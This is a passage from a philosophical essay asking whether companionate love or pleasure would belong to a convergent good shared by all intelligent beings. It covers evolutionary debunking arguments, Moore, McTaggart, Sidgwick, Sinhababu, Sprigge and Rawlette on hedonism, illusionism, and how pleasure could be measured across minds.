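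The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder way to limit the population. In the text reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology, Darwin replied that many human societies had limited their populations by killing infant girls, so he doubted that the method would be milder. His reply shows that humans have often been as harsh as bees, but it only partly answers Sidgwick, who was asking what a bee would want after thinking harder than most bees or humans do.

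Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned the worry into a general argument. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, so a realist has to say how selection relates to the truths about value. If there is no relation, it would be a coincidence if selection had led people to the truth. If the realist instead says that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth, that claim has to compete with the simpler explanation that parents who cared for their young had more surviving young, whether or not caring was good.

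Street concludes that antirealist theories of value fit the science better. Anyone asking what a convergent good consists of has already assumed that there is one, and need not accept her conclusion. But her reasoning can be applied to one value at a time. The parochiality test is a debunking argument of this kind. We ask whether the causes that led humans to value something would have done so just as well if it were not part of the convergent good. If they would, the fact that humans value it is no evidence that it belongs there.

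Some invented numbers show what the test can do. Suppose that a reader starts with a credence of 1% that love belongs to the convergent good. Humans had to raise slow-growing children and rely on their neighbours, so the probability that they would cherish love is 0.9 if it belongs and 0.9 if it doesn't. After taking into account that humans do cherish love, the reader's credence is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.01.

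It stays at 1%. Human devotion to love, however deep and widespread, has made no difference.

The test removes a reason to include love but gives no reason to exclude it, so a reader who started at 20% credence would stay there. The low starting credence therefore needs a separate justification, and the best one is that companionate love is very specific. Intelligent species might have evolved to cherish a mate, a hive, a birthplace, a line of ancestors or many other things, and someone with no reason to favour one of these over the rest should give each of them little credence.

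Wentworth's refusal is evidence of another sort, because it may be more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. A convergent good has to motivate beings who understand it, so if love belonged, a thoughtful person who considered it would seldom turn it down. Let the probability of such a refusal be 0.2 if love belongs and 0.6 if it does not. The 1% then becomes

(0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0034,

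or about 0.3%. With a start of 20%, the same refusal brings the credence down to about 8%, which would still be a serious possibility.

In reply to the general argument, Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that the realist can answer Street whether a certain normative claim is true or false. A similar defence of love might begin by supposing that attachment really is good. Selection would then have happened to push humans towards it, and their belief in its value would be correct. But this would do little to support love as a candidate for the convergent good, because beings with another history would not have had the same push and would need some other way to find out what humans had learned by luck. Pleasure has an evolutionary history too, so its defenders will have to explain why it does any better.

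### Can someone judge a feeling he has never had?

Several readers thought that Wentworth was in no position to refuse companionate love. In the comments on *How I Learned That I Don’t Feel Companionate Love*, one compared him to a person who had never felt joy and might say he had no use for it. The commenter thought this person would be wrong, because he already wanted to feel good and had just never experienced this way of doing so. Another reader disagreed, saying that emotions are part of how a mind is built, that there could be many equally valid ways to build one, and that people should not tell others which to adopt.

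The comparison with joy supports the case for love less than it seems to. If Wentworth should want love because it would make him feel good, then he already values pleasant experience and love is one source of it, which supports hedonism. If he should want love for some other reason, such as the value of the bond itself, then it isn't obvious that he wanted it all along.

The objection still weakens the evidence. Someone who turns down an unlabelled pill may be sensible, but his refusal is a poor guide to what the pill would do for him. If ignorance makes refusal equally likely whether or not love belongs, the credence goes back to 1%. If the probability of refusal is 0.5 when love belongs and 0.6 when it does not, the credence falls only to about 0.8%.

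People who feel love are not neutral judges either. They know what it is like, which Wentworth does not. But part of his complaint is that love changes what people care about, making them content with lives they would otherwise have found unsatisfactory. If that is true, their approval of love is partly an effect of love itself. Neither their approval nor his rejection is strong evidence, so the case against love has to rest mainly on its history and specificity.

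### Attachment and trust

Attachment might be valuable to any species whose members depend on one another. One commenter on *But You’d Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?* compared love to drinking at a party. When everyone knows that everyone else has lowered their guard, people take risks they would normally avoid, and they make friends and allies more quickly. Being the only one affected is dangerous, which might explain why people care so much whether someone really loves them. Another commenter thought that teams whose members value each other for their own sake need fewer secrets and fewer layers of management, and that their members are less likely to leave when things go badly.

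Manoli made a similar point about animals. According to Marks, he thinks attachment matters too much to survival to depend on a single receptor.

This reply somewhat weakens the charge that love is peculiar to humans. It may even explain why beings would value attachment for its own sake. A partner who stays only for the benefits will leave when they end, so it is safer to rely on someone whose loyalty doesn't depend on them. Selection could then favour real loyalty over a calculated imitation, on Earth and elsewhere.

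But a species can get trust in other ways. Worker bees cooperate closely without forming lasting pairs, and beings that could inspect one another's intentions, or easily enforce agreements, might have little use for affection. The argument therefore supports some form of dependable commitment, which need not involve affection. And if attachment did spread because it was useful, beings would agree on its value because of selection, which is poor evidence that anything is good. This reply does more to show that love could be widely valued than that beings would be right to value it.

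### Moore and McTaggart on love

The Cambridge philosophers G. E. Moore and J. M. E. McTaggart counted love among the greatest goods without appealing to its origin. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore proposed testing whether a thing is good for its own sake by asking whether it would be good if it existed alone. He concluded that personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful objects are by far the most valuable things we know of.

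McTaggart argued that love is for a person and not for the person's qualities, as Bieber (2014) explains in *Love and Ethics in the Works of J. M. E. McTaggart*. Hero-worshipping a footballer is a mistake, because skill at football does not merit that much admiration. But a man may come to love a woman after noticing something as slight as the colour of her eyes, and nobody thinks his love is a mistake for that reason. McTaggart wrote that love "justifies itself, regardless of what causes produce it". He compared the cause to the key of a safe, which may be worth very little although the safe is full of gold.

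That is a good answer to anyone who says that love is worthless because a hormone causes it. But the parochiality test concerns why people believe that love is valuable, and McTaggart's example takes that value for granted. A cheap key does not make the gold in the safe less valuable, but if the owner had grown up in a family that called every metal gold, he would have a reason to get the contents tested.

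McTaggart also thought that enough love would be better than any amount of knowledge, virtue, pleasure or intensity of consciousness. Each further unit of these other goods might add less value than the last, so that their total value approached a limit, while each further unit of love added as much as the one before. In an invented example, k units of knowledge are worth 60k/(k + 10) and each unit of love is worth 1. Any amount of knowledge is then worth less than 60, so 60 units of love are better. Bieber objects that McTaggart gives no reason to think love is the only good whose value has no limit, since the same might be true of virtue.

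McTaggart didn't claim to have proved his ranking, but he thought that a person who reflected on the various goods would see that it was right. Hastings Rashdall, a contemporary with a very similar ethical theory, reflected on them and thought that virtue came first. McTaggart told him that it would be better to be rather less virtuous in heaven than rather more virtuous in hell, and admitted that neither could argue the point further. If reflection left these two in disagreement, we have little reason to expect it to lead an intelligent being with no attachments to McTaggart's view.

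McTaggart had another argument, which doesn't rely on human biology. He believed that reality consists ultimately of persons, and that love is the right response to another person once one sees that person truly and in harmony with oneself. Any person, human or not, could in principle follow this reasoning. But it depends on a metaphysics that few philosophers now accept. The emotion he had in mind was also "passionate, all-absorbing, all-consuming", which doesn't sound much like the steady affection that Wentworth lacks.

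### Love and concern for others

One of the readers who tried to persuade Wentworth said that love had let them care about other people directly, and not through morality, empathy or guilt. But wanting someone's life to go well does not require warmth towards that person, so excluding love from the convergent good need not exclude concern for other people. A surgeon may work all night to save a stranger she will never meet again. Wentworth himself says he is glad, on some level, when other people succeed in pursuing their values, and that he gives this some weight even when he dislikes what they are doing.

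Companionate love is also partial. A man who loves his sister wants good things for her in particular, and would not accept an equally deserving stranger in her place. Concern for others can be impartial, and impartial concern depends less on biology. A being that already thinks its own suffering matters can ask what makes the suffering of others different, even if it has never had a friend or a mate. Sidgwick's superior bee might come to object to the killing of her brothers without ever wanting their company.

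As Bieber describes Sidgwick's position, people may act from affection for particular individuals instead of from a wider benevolence, because such affection is pleasant and tends to increase happiness overall. Sidgwick did not count the affection as good in itself. A hedonist can therefore encourage love without including it in the list of intrinsic goods. Dai noted that love could still belong on that list if the convergent good turned out to include variety.

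Concern for others might still be partly parochial. Hale writes in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* that Darwin traced truly other-regarding moral feeling to parental and filial instincts, so it may share an origin with love. The parochiality test would then apply to the human feeling of concern too. The argument that one being's suffering is as important as another's might survive the test, since it could appeal to a mind without those instincts, provided that the mind found it motivating.

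Negative utilitarianism and preference utilitarianism both require each being to care about what happens to everyone. So does the altruistic version of hedonism, Dai's favourite candidate. If concern for others proved to be as parochial as love, the candidate least weakened would be the selfish version of hedonism, in which each being seeks pleasant experience for itself.

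## The case for pleasant experience

People seem to learn that pleasure is good just by feeling it. A woman who holds a burnt hand under cold water doesn't need a theory or a particular culture to learn that the relief is good. This makes pleasure a natural first candidate for the convergent good. If having a pleasant experience is enough to learn that it is good, any mind that feels anything could learn this, whatever its body or history, whereas only beings that form attachments can experience love.

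But this shows at most that pleasure is good. Hedonists also claim that nothing else is good for its own sake, and it isn't obvious how anyone could learn that from a pleasant experience.

### Sinhababu's reliability argument

Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, tries to establish both claims by asking how people come by their moral beliefs. He has three premises:

1. A process is as reliable as the share of its beliefs that are true.
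2. Phenomenal introspection, which means attending to what an experience is like, reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is independently reliable in producing moral beliefs.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

The first premise is a definition. If a process produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 of them are true, someone who knows nothing else about one of those beliefs should give it a credence of 95.4%. It is hard to measure the reliability of a moral process without assuming which moral beliefs are true. Sinhababu suggests checking how often the process produces true beliefs about nonmoral questions, whether it produces contradictory moral beliefs, and whether, given its history, it could be reliable only by coincidence.

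Introspection works well on nonmoral questions. People can tell by introspection that a sound is loud, and they can accurately describe what a dream was like even though the dream misrepresented the world. Sinhababu thinks the same kind of attention reveals the goodness of pleasure. He compares this to Galileo, who had reason to trust what his telescope showed of Jupiter's moons because it had accurately shown distant things on Earth.

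The third premise rests on moral disagreement and evolution. Many societies have thought it right to slaughter their neighbours and many others have thought it monstrous, so whatever process produced these judgements must often have been wrong. Evolution gives no reason to expect moral judgements to be more reliable, since true moral beliefs have no obvious survival value. The premise includes the word "independently" because people can pass on moral truths through inference and testimony, but only if somebody has some moral truths to begin with.

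The second premise is the weakest. Everyone agrees that pleasure feels good, and introspection can establish this. It is a further claim that pleasure is worth bringing about, and critics suspect hedonists of using the word "good" to assume it without argument. Some people attend to their pleasures and still deny that they are good in this further sense. They may think that the best state of mind is one without cravings, and that pleasure matters only when it leads to that state. Sinhababu counts disagreement against other ways of forming moral beliefs, so he ought to count it against introspection too. He could reply that a theory has distorted these people's reports, but a defender of friendship could say the same about anyone who denies that friendship is good.

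The argument also falls short of showing that pleasure is the only good. Introspection, as Sinhababu describes it, produces beliefs only about experience, so it couldn't detect the value of knowledge or friendship even if they had any. If the other sources of moral belief are as unreliable as he says, we lose our reasons for thinking that friendship is good, but we don't gain a reason for thinking that it isn't. To rule out other goods, he needs a low starting credence in each of them. He does appeal to simplicity, but mainly to support the further claim that goodness is pleasure. He thinks ethicists might reach that conclusion in the way chemists decided that water is H2O, without testing all the water in the world.

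Sinhababu admits that another small but reliable source of moral belief might exist, and says that finding one would be a breakthrough. This possibility matters for a convergent good because other minds may have ways of knowing that humans lack.

### Goodness as a felt quality

The Edinburgh philosopher Timothy Sprigge and the American philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette hold that the felt quality of pleasure is its goodness, which is a closer connection than reliable detection.

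Sprigge (1988), in *The Rational Foundations of Ethics*, asked whether any rational method would eventually lead everyone who used it competently to the same value judgements. He thought that we experience goodness directly, as the attractive or "sparkling" quality of what we enjoy, and badness as the forbidding quality of what we don't. He identified these qualities with pleasure and pain, in a broad sense that includes the unpleasantness of a boring lecture.

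Sprigge's account also explains why pleasure motivates, as a convergent good must. He thought that pleasure by its nature tends to make a mind act to keep it. In his view, a creature that calmly sought agony and fled delight would be absurd, not just unusual. He did not accept masochists as examples, because he thought the pain they seek has a pleasurable quality. If he is right, no mind could feel pleasure and be wholly indifferent to it. But this requires a necessary connection between a feeling and its effects, of the kind that philosophers influenced by David Hume reject. If the connection is only a fact about how animals on Earth happen to work, minds elsewhere might feel pleasure and do nothing about it.

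Sprigge argues from metaphysics that only pleasure is good. In his example, a university library is failing to buy philosophy books, and someone may think this bad even if no reader ever notices. Sprigge says that such judgements belong to a picture of the world that people construct together, and that they are true only in the sense that they work well for us. He holds that literal truth about value requires a quality that somebody feels, because value, like colour as we see it, exists only in experience. This argument will not persuade readers who think that gaps can make a library worse whatever anyone feels, unless they also accept his metaphysics.

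Rawlette (2008), in *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism*, argued that all positive experiences share a quality that only the word "goodness" describes accurately. In her essay *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, she holds that the positive qualities of experience are good by definition, because they are what "good" fundamentally means. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, she describes intrinsic goodness as one of the qualities of conscious experience, so that someone who feels joy is experiencing goodness itself. On a view like hers, children get the concept of goodness from feeling good, just as they get the concept of yellow from seeing yellow things.

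Even if people get the concept this way, its origin doesn't settle what it applies to now. Children learn about numbers by counting fingers and toys, and later apply numbers to things that nobody could count. People likewise call a promise or a library good, and Rawlette has to show that they are mistaken if they mean more by this than its effects on experience.

Critics have also put the difficulty as a dilemma. If goodness is outside the natural world, direct acquaintance with a feeling, which is part of that world, doesn't reveal it. If goodness is a natural property, acquaintance with pleasure shows what pleasure is like, but we still need an argument that pleasure is the property the word "good" refers to. Rawlette's account of where the concept of goodness comes from and Sinhababu's appeal to simplicity are both attempts at that argument.

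### An argument about every possible mind

Sinhababu has a second argument, which matters more here because it is about all possible minds from the start. Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, sets it out in three steps:

1. Something is good if and only if it should please every possible being that has pleasant or unpleasant feelings and takes them to be about something objective.
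2. Something should please a being if and only if it makes that being's pleasure accurate.
3. The only thing that makes pleasure accurate for all such beings is pleasure.

In the third step, Sinhababu treats feelings such as hope as perceptions, which can be accurate or inaccurate. The standard of accuracy is resemblance. A portrait is accurate if it looks like the sitter, and empathy is accurate if the empathiser feels what the other person feels. Hope is pleasant, so it is accurate when the thing hoped for is pleasant too. Other standards give different results for different beings. For instance, if pleasure represented whatever usually causes it, a vulture's pleasure would represent carrion.

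Many things represent without resemblance, as when the smell of smoke indicates a fire. Sinhababu's main reason for choosing resemblance is that no other natural standard would give all beings the same answer. That won't persuade anyone who doubts that morality is universal, but a reader who supposes there is a convergent good has already granted its universality. The argument is therefore stronger under this supposition than in an open debate about moral realism.

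It also falls short of what a convergent good requires. Sinhababu stresses that the good is what *should* please all these beings, and that no one set of things actually does. A being might learn that its hopes are inaccurate in his sense and still keep them.

### Moore on "pleasure alone"

G. E. Moore thought that hedonists had confused the claim that pleasure is good with the claim that it is the only good. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (Standard Ebooks edition), he attacks only the second claim and says he will not dispute the first.

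John Stuart Mill argued that pleasure is good because people desire it. He thought the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. Moore replied that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means deserving to be desired, as "detestable" means deserving to be detested. So even if every intelligent being in the galaxy pursued pleasure, it would remain an open question whether pleasure deserved to be pursued.

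Moore raised the same kind of question against any definition of goodness. We can fully understand "pleasant" and still sensibly ask whether a torturer's pleasure is good. Rawlette (2016) defends her definition against this argument in *The feeling of value*. One common reply is that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it is. This reply helps Sinhababu, who presents the identity of pleasure and goodness as a discovery, more than it helps someone who says the two are connected by definition.

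Moore tests the value of pleasure by imagining it existing alone. He takes his first example from Plato's *Philebus*, in which Socrates offers Protarchus a life of the greatest pleasures without memory, knowledge or true belief. Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself, or remember that he ever had. Socrates calls this the life of an oyster, and Protarchus, who had said he would need nothing besides pleasure, has no answer. A hedonist can reply that by "pleasure" he always meant conscious pleasure. Moore accepts this and repeats the test, imagining consciousness of pleasure and nothing else. He thinks nobody could find this very desirable, however much of it there was.

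Henry Sidgwick, the hedonist whom Moore took most seriously, had used a similar test to reach the opposite conclusion. Knowing the truth or contemplating beauty seemed to him not worth having for its own sake without the feelings that go with it. He inferred that the value must lie in the happiness. Moore answered that the value may belong to the combination of the happiness and its object. In an invented example, looking at a landscape without enjoyment is worth 0, the same enjoyment without any object is worth 1, and enjoying the landscape is worth 10. Sidgwick would be right that the looking has no value by itself, but wrong to credit the enjoyment with all 10.

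So even if nothing valuable is left without pleasure, it does not follow that only pleasure is valuable. Roger Crisp relies on a similar inference in *Perfectionism and Hedonism*. He describes a woman who writes a great novel out of aesthetic duty but enjoys neither the work nor the praise, and he doubts that her life is good for her. Many readers will share this doubt, but it is compatible with Moore's view that enjoyment and achievement together are worth more than the enjoyment alone.

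Crisp, like Plato, uses an oyster as an example. He imagines a soul in heaven that must choose between the life of a plant, which has no experiences, and the life of an oyster, which has mild pleasures like those of someone floating drunk in a warm bath. The oyster will live for ten years and the plant for as long as the soul likes. Most people would choose the oyster, which suggests that pleasure has some value. This is compatible with Plato's example, which suggests that pleasure is not the only thing of value.

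Moore is less convincing when he says what else is good. He asks the reader to picture a very beautiful world and a heap of filth that no human being will ever see, and thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist. Crisp quotes Jonathan Glover, who imagined meeting Moore on a train as he leaned out of the window to spray paint on the walls of a dark tunnel. Glover could not prove him irrational, but he would not join in, except perhaps out of politeness. If two English philosophers can disagree so completely about unseen beauty, a being with other senses is unlikely to settle on Moore's answer. Moore's objection to the word "only" still stands, because it doesn't depend on that answer.

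### Does evolution explain the belief away?

Pleasure evolved, as love did, so the parochiality test applies to it too. We need to separate what animals enjoy from the belief that enjoyment is good.

What animals enjoy depends on their species. Humans like sugar because their ancestors needed ripe fruit, and vultures like carrion because their ancestors needed to eat carcasses. Hedonism can accept this because it holds that the pleasure is good, not the food that causes it. A vulture's pleasure in a carcass therefore counts as much as a human's equal pleasure in a peach.

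The belief that pleasure is good is harder to defend. Pleasure can guide behaviour only if the animal treats it as worth having, so natural selection would produce creatures that welcome pleasure whether or not it was good. When some of these creatures became able to think about value, they would naturally call pleasure good. The same kind of explanation made the human devotion to love useless as evidence.

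Hedonists answer that the belief has another cause. People think that pleasure is good because they feel its goodness, and they would not have felt it if it had not been there. Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 30% that pleasure is good in the relevant sense. If selection would have produced the belief in any case, the credence stays at 30%. If people really do perceive the goodness of pleasure, the probability that they would hold the belief might be 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is not. The credence then becomes

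(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

All the figures are invented. The argument from debunking depends on whether people perceive goodness or only feel a pull towards more of the same experience. The parochiality test can't decide that, so the argument leads back to Sinhababu's second premise.

Sinhababu thinks evolutionary debunking arguments don't undermine introspection, because its success with nonmoral experience shows that it works. But whether our ancestors thought loud sounds were good made no difference to natural selection, while how they judged their pleasures and pains made a large difference. Introspection's success with nonmoral experience is therefore weaker evidence that it is reliable about the goodness of pleasure.

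The other objection to love, that it is too specific, still applies less to pleasure. Learning from what feels good and bad is a more general feature of animal design than love is, and beings that cherish quite different things might all enjoy having them. This supports a higher starting credence that pleasure is a universal good than that love is, provided that intelligent beings usually feel anything at all.

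Hedonists can also use debunking arguments against rival views. Crisp suggests that hunters who brought home more food gained esteem and status, and that people who value achievement for its own sake try harder than those who want only the enjoyment it brings. Cultural evolution could therefore have taught people to value achievement for its own sake, even though its real value lay in the enjoyment. Crisp adds that the standard for a great achievement is arbitrary, since nobody would admire *War and Peace* as much if everyone could write as well as Tolstoy.

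The usefulness of believing that achievement is good plausibly explains why people prize it, but believing that pleasure is good was useful too. Without the claim that we perceive the goodness of pleasure directly, the debunking argument would undermine both beliefs.

### From my pleasure to anyone's

People can introspect only on their own experience. Someone who learns from a warm bath that pleasure is good has learned this only about her own pleasure, but under most versions of hedonism, she should care about everyone's.

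Sinhababu argues by analogy from the goodness of one's own pleasure to the goodness of other people's. Someone who notices that her own experiences of sound have volume should expect other people's to have volume too. Likewise, if her pleasure is good, she should expect theirs to be good. He extends this to animals and any other beings that can feel pleasure.

If goodness is a quality of the experience, this seems right, since it would be strange for the same feeling to be good when one person has it and not when another does. But the conclusion is only that another person's pleasure is good, and someone could accept that and still ask why she should do anything about it. The volume analogy doesn't help here, because loud music in a stranger's headphones gives her no reason to turn it down if she can't hear it.

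Sidgwick called the relation between self-interest and impartial concern "the profoundest problem of Ethics". He thought it self-evident that one should promote the happiness of all. But he thought someone could accept this and still hold it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end. The two principles often conflict. Sidgwick saw that they would agree if God rewarded benevolence, but he could find no empirical proof that they always do.

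In the Standard Ebooks text of the chapter, Moore denies any such conflict. He argues that the goodness of a pleasure doesn't belong to the person who has it. If it is good that I have a certain pleasure, then it is good absolutely, and everyone has as much reason as I do to want me to have it. Egoists who say that each person's happiness is the sole good contradict themselves, because they are claiming that millions of different things are each the only good.

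That refutes an egoist who talks about what is good absolutely. Sidgwick had already pointed out that the egoist need not talk this way. He can say instead that each person has most reason to seek his own happiness, which is no more contradictory than telling every runner in a race to try to win. Moore replies that "a rational end for himself" makes no sense unless the end is good absolutely, but the egoist denies this.

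The selfish reading would also make pleasure an odd convergent good. Two beings could both accept that each should maximise its own pleasure and still disagree about which future is best, for example if they were fighting over the only star within reach. For beings to agree about outcomes, a convergent good has to count everyone's pleasure, or at least count pleasure in a way that doesn't depend on who is judging.

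The utilitarian philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have tried to resolve Sidgwick's conflict by appealing to evolution. Natural selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their families, so the two philosophers think we should distrust the intuition that one's own happiness matters more. Selection doesn't easily explain the judgement that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, since acting on that would usually have left fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people reach impartial benevolence by reason, much as they reach truths of higher mathematics that were no use to their ancestors. If this is right, beings elsewhere could reach it too.

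Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, replies that this argument defeats itself. Impartial benevolence requires us to promote everyone's good, but it doesn't specify what that good is. To specify it, de Lazari-Radek and Singer need beliefs such as that suffering is bad, and natural selection explains those at least as easily as it explains selfishness. If they reject selfishness because evolution explains it, they must also give up the belief that suffering is bad, which leaves impartial benevolence with no good to promote. If they reply that we know directly from experience that suffering is bad, an egoist can claim that the special importance of his own happiness is just as evident to him.

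The second half of Kahane's dilemma seems weaker. How a toothache feels is part of the toothache, so I know it by direct acquaintance. But the claim that my toothache matters more because it is mine compares it with other people's, and I can't establish that by attending to my own pain. Direct acquaintance might therefore protect the belief that pain is bad without also protecting egoism. This defence works only if acquaintance can reveal value at all.

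Darwin also suggested that concern for others may have grown out of family instincts. Beings without those instincts might notice that strangers suffer as they do and still not care.

Sprigge thought that fully imagining another person's pain would be enough to give anyone a motive to stop it. On his account, the idea of something bad is itself unpleasant, and a mind tends to act to get rid of unpleasant things. He thought we are selfish because we don't quite believe in other people's feelings. Even a sadist fails to see his victim's pain as it is, because he imagines it with an exciting quality that it doesn't have for the victim.

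An easier way to get rid of an unpleasant thought is to think about something else, and Sprigge admitted that he mostly did this himself. He answered that someone who wants to live in the light of the truth won't turn away, but a being may lack that wish. His hedonism also leaves some room for each being to favour itself, because he didn't want impartial concern to take over completely. That concern grows out of each mind's effort to improve its own experience, so he thought it would be strange to condemn the effort as immoral. He also thought that without this effort people would lose much of the variety in how they experience the world.

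### If experience is not what it seems

All these arguments assume that pleasure has a felt quality and that people can tell what it is like. Illusionists about consciousness, such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett, deny this. They accept that people are in pain and enjoy their food, but they hold that experience lacks the private, directly known qualities it seems to have. In their view, the brain misrepresents its own states as having these qualities.

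If they are right, introspection is unreliable about the thing Sinhababu needs it for. His second premise then fails, but his attack on all the other sources of moral belief still stands, so what remains of the reliability argument supports moral scepticism. Rawlette would face a similar problem, because if goodness is a felt quality and there are no felt qualities, then nothing is good. The argument about every possible mind would also lose its last step, because hope and its object would have no quality to share.

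One objection is that people can maximise pleasure whichever theory of mind is true. People drank water before they knew what it was made of, and a doctor can give morphine without having a view about consciousness.

That is true, and it defends hedonism as a policy, but not the original reason for adopting it. Pleasure was a strong candidate because its goodness seemed evident to anyone who felt it. If pleasure is only a brain state that makes an animal repeat what it was doing, we need to explain why that state is good. The most likely explanation is that the animal wants it, which is closer to preference utilitarianism than to hedonism.

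Illusionism would also make pleasure look more parochial. If pleasure is a felt quality, there is a fact about whether an alien has it, even if we can't find out. If it is instead a set of mechanisms in the brains of animals on Earth, an alien might have half of them, or have them in separate parts of its body. There might then be no fact about whether the alien has pleasure.

Illusionism is a minority view among philosophers, and most people find it hard to believe about their own pain. For a reader who thinks it is unlikely to be true, it only slightly weakens the arguments from introspection.

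### Would a very intelligent machine discover that pleasure is good?

One critic of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, argues that a superintelligence would come to see pleasure as worth pursuing. The critic borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. His preference seems irrational, even though he has no false beliefs about calendars or about what the agony will be like. The critic thinks that a fully rational man would drop this preference, and that a machine far more intelligent than any human would likewise see that pleasure, unlike paperclips, is worth pursuing.

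Parfit's man, however, makes no mistake in reasoning, and his preferences may be perfectly consistent. The example suggests that an aim can be irrational, but it doesn't show that more intelligence would remove it. Thinking harder makes a set of beliefs more coherent, but there may be many coherent sets, and a being that started with different beliefs may have no way to tell which one is true. The critic believes reasoning can also give a mind new insights, and puts the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true at about 50%.

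The critic also admits that a machine that is not conscious might never learn that pleasure matters, because it would not know what pleasure is like. But a machine that powerful might have to be conscious, or it might work out the value of consciousness without being conscious. It might also try to become conscious, as people might try an unfamiliar experience if many alien species told them it was the best thing there is.

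The first is a guess about consciousness. The second removes hedonism's main advantage, because a mind that can recognise that pleasure is good without feeling any must be relying on something other than introspection, and it might discover other goods the same way. The third works only for a machine that already wants whatever is good, which Dung's paperclip maker does not.

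## What maximising pleasure leaves undecided

Two civilisations could both accept hedonism and still build very different worlds if they disagreed about what counts as more pleasure. One might turn its galaxy into computers that all run the same hour of bliss, while the other might settle its galaxy with people who lead long, happy and varied lives.

A hedonist has to decide how to measure pleasure, whether it must come from something real, whether repeating an experience adds any value, and how to combine the pleasures of different individuals. Forethought includes questions of this kind among its free parameters.

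### Twice as pleasant

In 1871 an anonymous critic reviewed a book by the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wanted to treat pleasure mathematically. The critic objected that this would require us to say that the pleasure of a beefsteak is to the pleasure of a glass of beer "as five to four", and that those words conveyed no particular meaning. Skyrms and Narens (2019) quote the review in *Measuring the hedonimeter* and try to give such ratios a meaning. Jevons himself wrote that we can "seldom or never affirm" that one pleasure is an exact multiple of another (quoted in *Economic essays*).

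A hedonist who wants to maximise pleasure needs to know how many times as intense one pleasure is as another, because a ranking of pleasures can't be added up. For example, if we multiply intensity by duration, a life of 40 years at a constant intensity of 8 contains 320 units of pleasure, and a life of 80 years at a constant intensity of 5 contains 400 (all figures invented).

| Scale for intensity | Short life | Long life | Which has more pleasure? |
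|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 × 40 = 320 | 5 × 80 = 400 | Long |
| Every intensity doubled | 16 × 40 = 640 | 10 × 80 = 800 | Long |
| Zero moved up by 3 | 5 × 40 = 200 | 2 × 80 = 160 | Short |
| Every intensity squared | 64 × 40 = 2,560 | 25 × 80 = 2,000 | Short |

On all four scales, every moment of the short life is more pleasant than any moment of the long one. If that ranking is all we know, we have no reason to prefer one scale to another, so we can't tell which life contains more pleasure.

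Skyrms and Narens use time to fix the scale, an idea they develop from a 1997 paper by Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. Suppose a woman judges that two hours of a quiet walk are exactly as good as one hour of dancing. Then the dancing is twice as pleasant as the walk. An episode that lasts no time has no value, so zero is the intensity at which more time makes things neither better nor worse. Squaring the intensities or moving the zero would contradict her judgements. Doubling them all would be consistent with her judgements, but it would never change which of her episodes is better.

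This gives "twice as pleasant" an exact meaning within one mind, but it requires some idealisation. The person must be able to compare any two episodes, and enough of a weak pleasure must always match a strong one. Skyrms and Narens concede that these assumptions are psychologically questionable. The second fails for someone who would not give up an hour of ecstasy for any number of years of mild contentment, so for that person the two pleasures have no finite ratio.

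Comparing different minds is harder, because each person's unit is still arbitrary. In an example from the same paper, Peter gets 5 from one option and 4 from another, while Paul gets 2 and 3, so the sums are equal. If Peter's figures are multiplied by 100, his preferred option has the higher total, 502 to 403, but if Paul's are multiplied instead, his does, 304 to 205. Neither man's judgements about his own pleasures give a reason to choose one scaling over the other.

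In the late nineteenth century, the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed a common unit of pleasure, the smallest increase that a mind can notice. He counted every such increase as equal, whoever felt it. He also imagined a "psychophysical machine" that would continually record the height of a person's pleasure (the passage is reproduced under *hedonimetry*). Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, defend a version of this unit for the utilities that economists infer from choices. People's ability to tell alternatives apart is limited and measurable, which is enough to determine an almost unique utility scale for each person.

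*Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* argues that one person's smallest noticeable step should count the same as another's. It relies on the principle that a change should go ahead if at least half of a group perceivably prefer it and the others are worse off by too little to notice. If a step for Ann counted ten times as much as a step for Ben, a loss slightly too small for Ann to notice could outweigh a gain that Ben does notice, which the principle forbids.

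That is persuasive for Ann and Ben, who presumably have similar minds. But an animal might be able to feel only agony, indifference or delight. The principle would count its rescue from agony to indifference as a single step, worth no more than the difference between a good cup of coffee and a very slightly better one. The principle fails because the smallest change the animal can notice is enormous.

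Edgeworth thought that individuals differ in how much pleasure they can feel. According to *Edgeworth’s exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he represented each person by a function that included their capacity for pleasure. He also denied that the greatest total happiness must involve equal shares. The differences could be much larger among minds unlike ours. Suppose a human can distinguish 100 steps between indifference and the greatest delight, and an artificial mind can distinguish 10,000. If we count steps, one moment of the machine's greatest delight is worth 100 of the human's, and a civilisation maximising pleasure would build minds with the finest discrimination it could manage. If we treat every mind's greatest delight as equal, it would build whichever blissful minds took the fewest resources to run.

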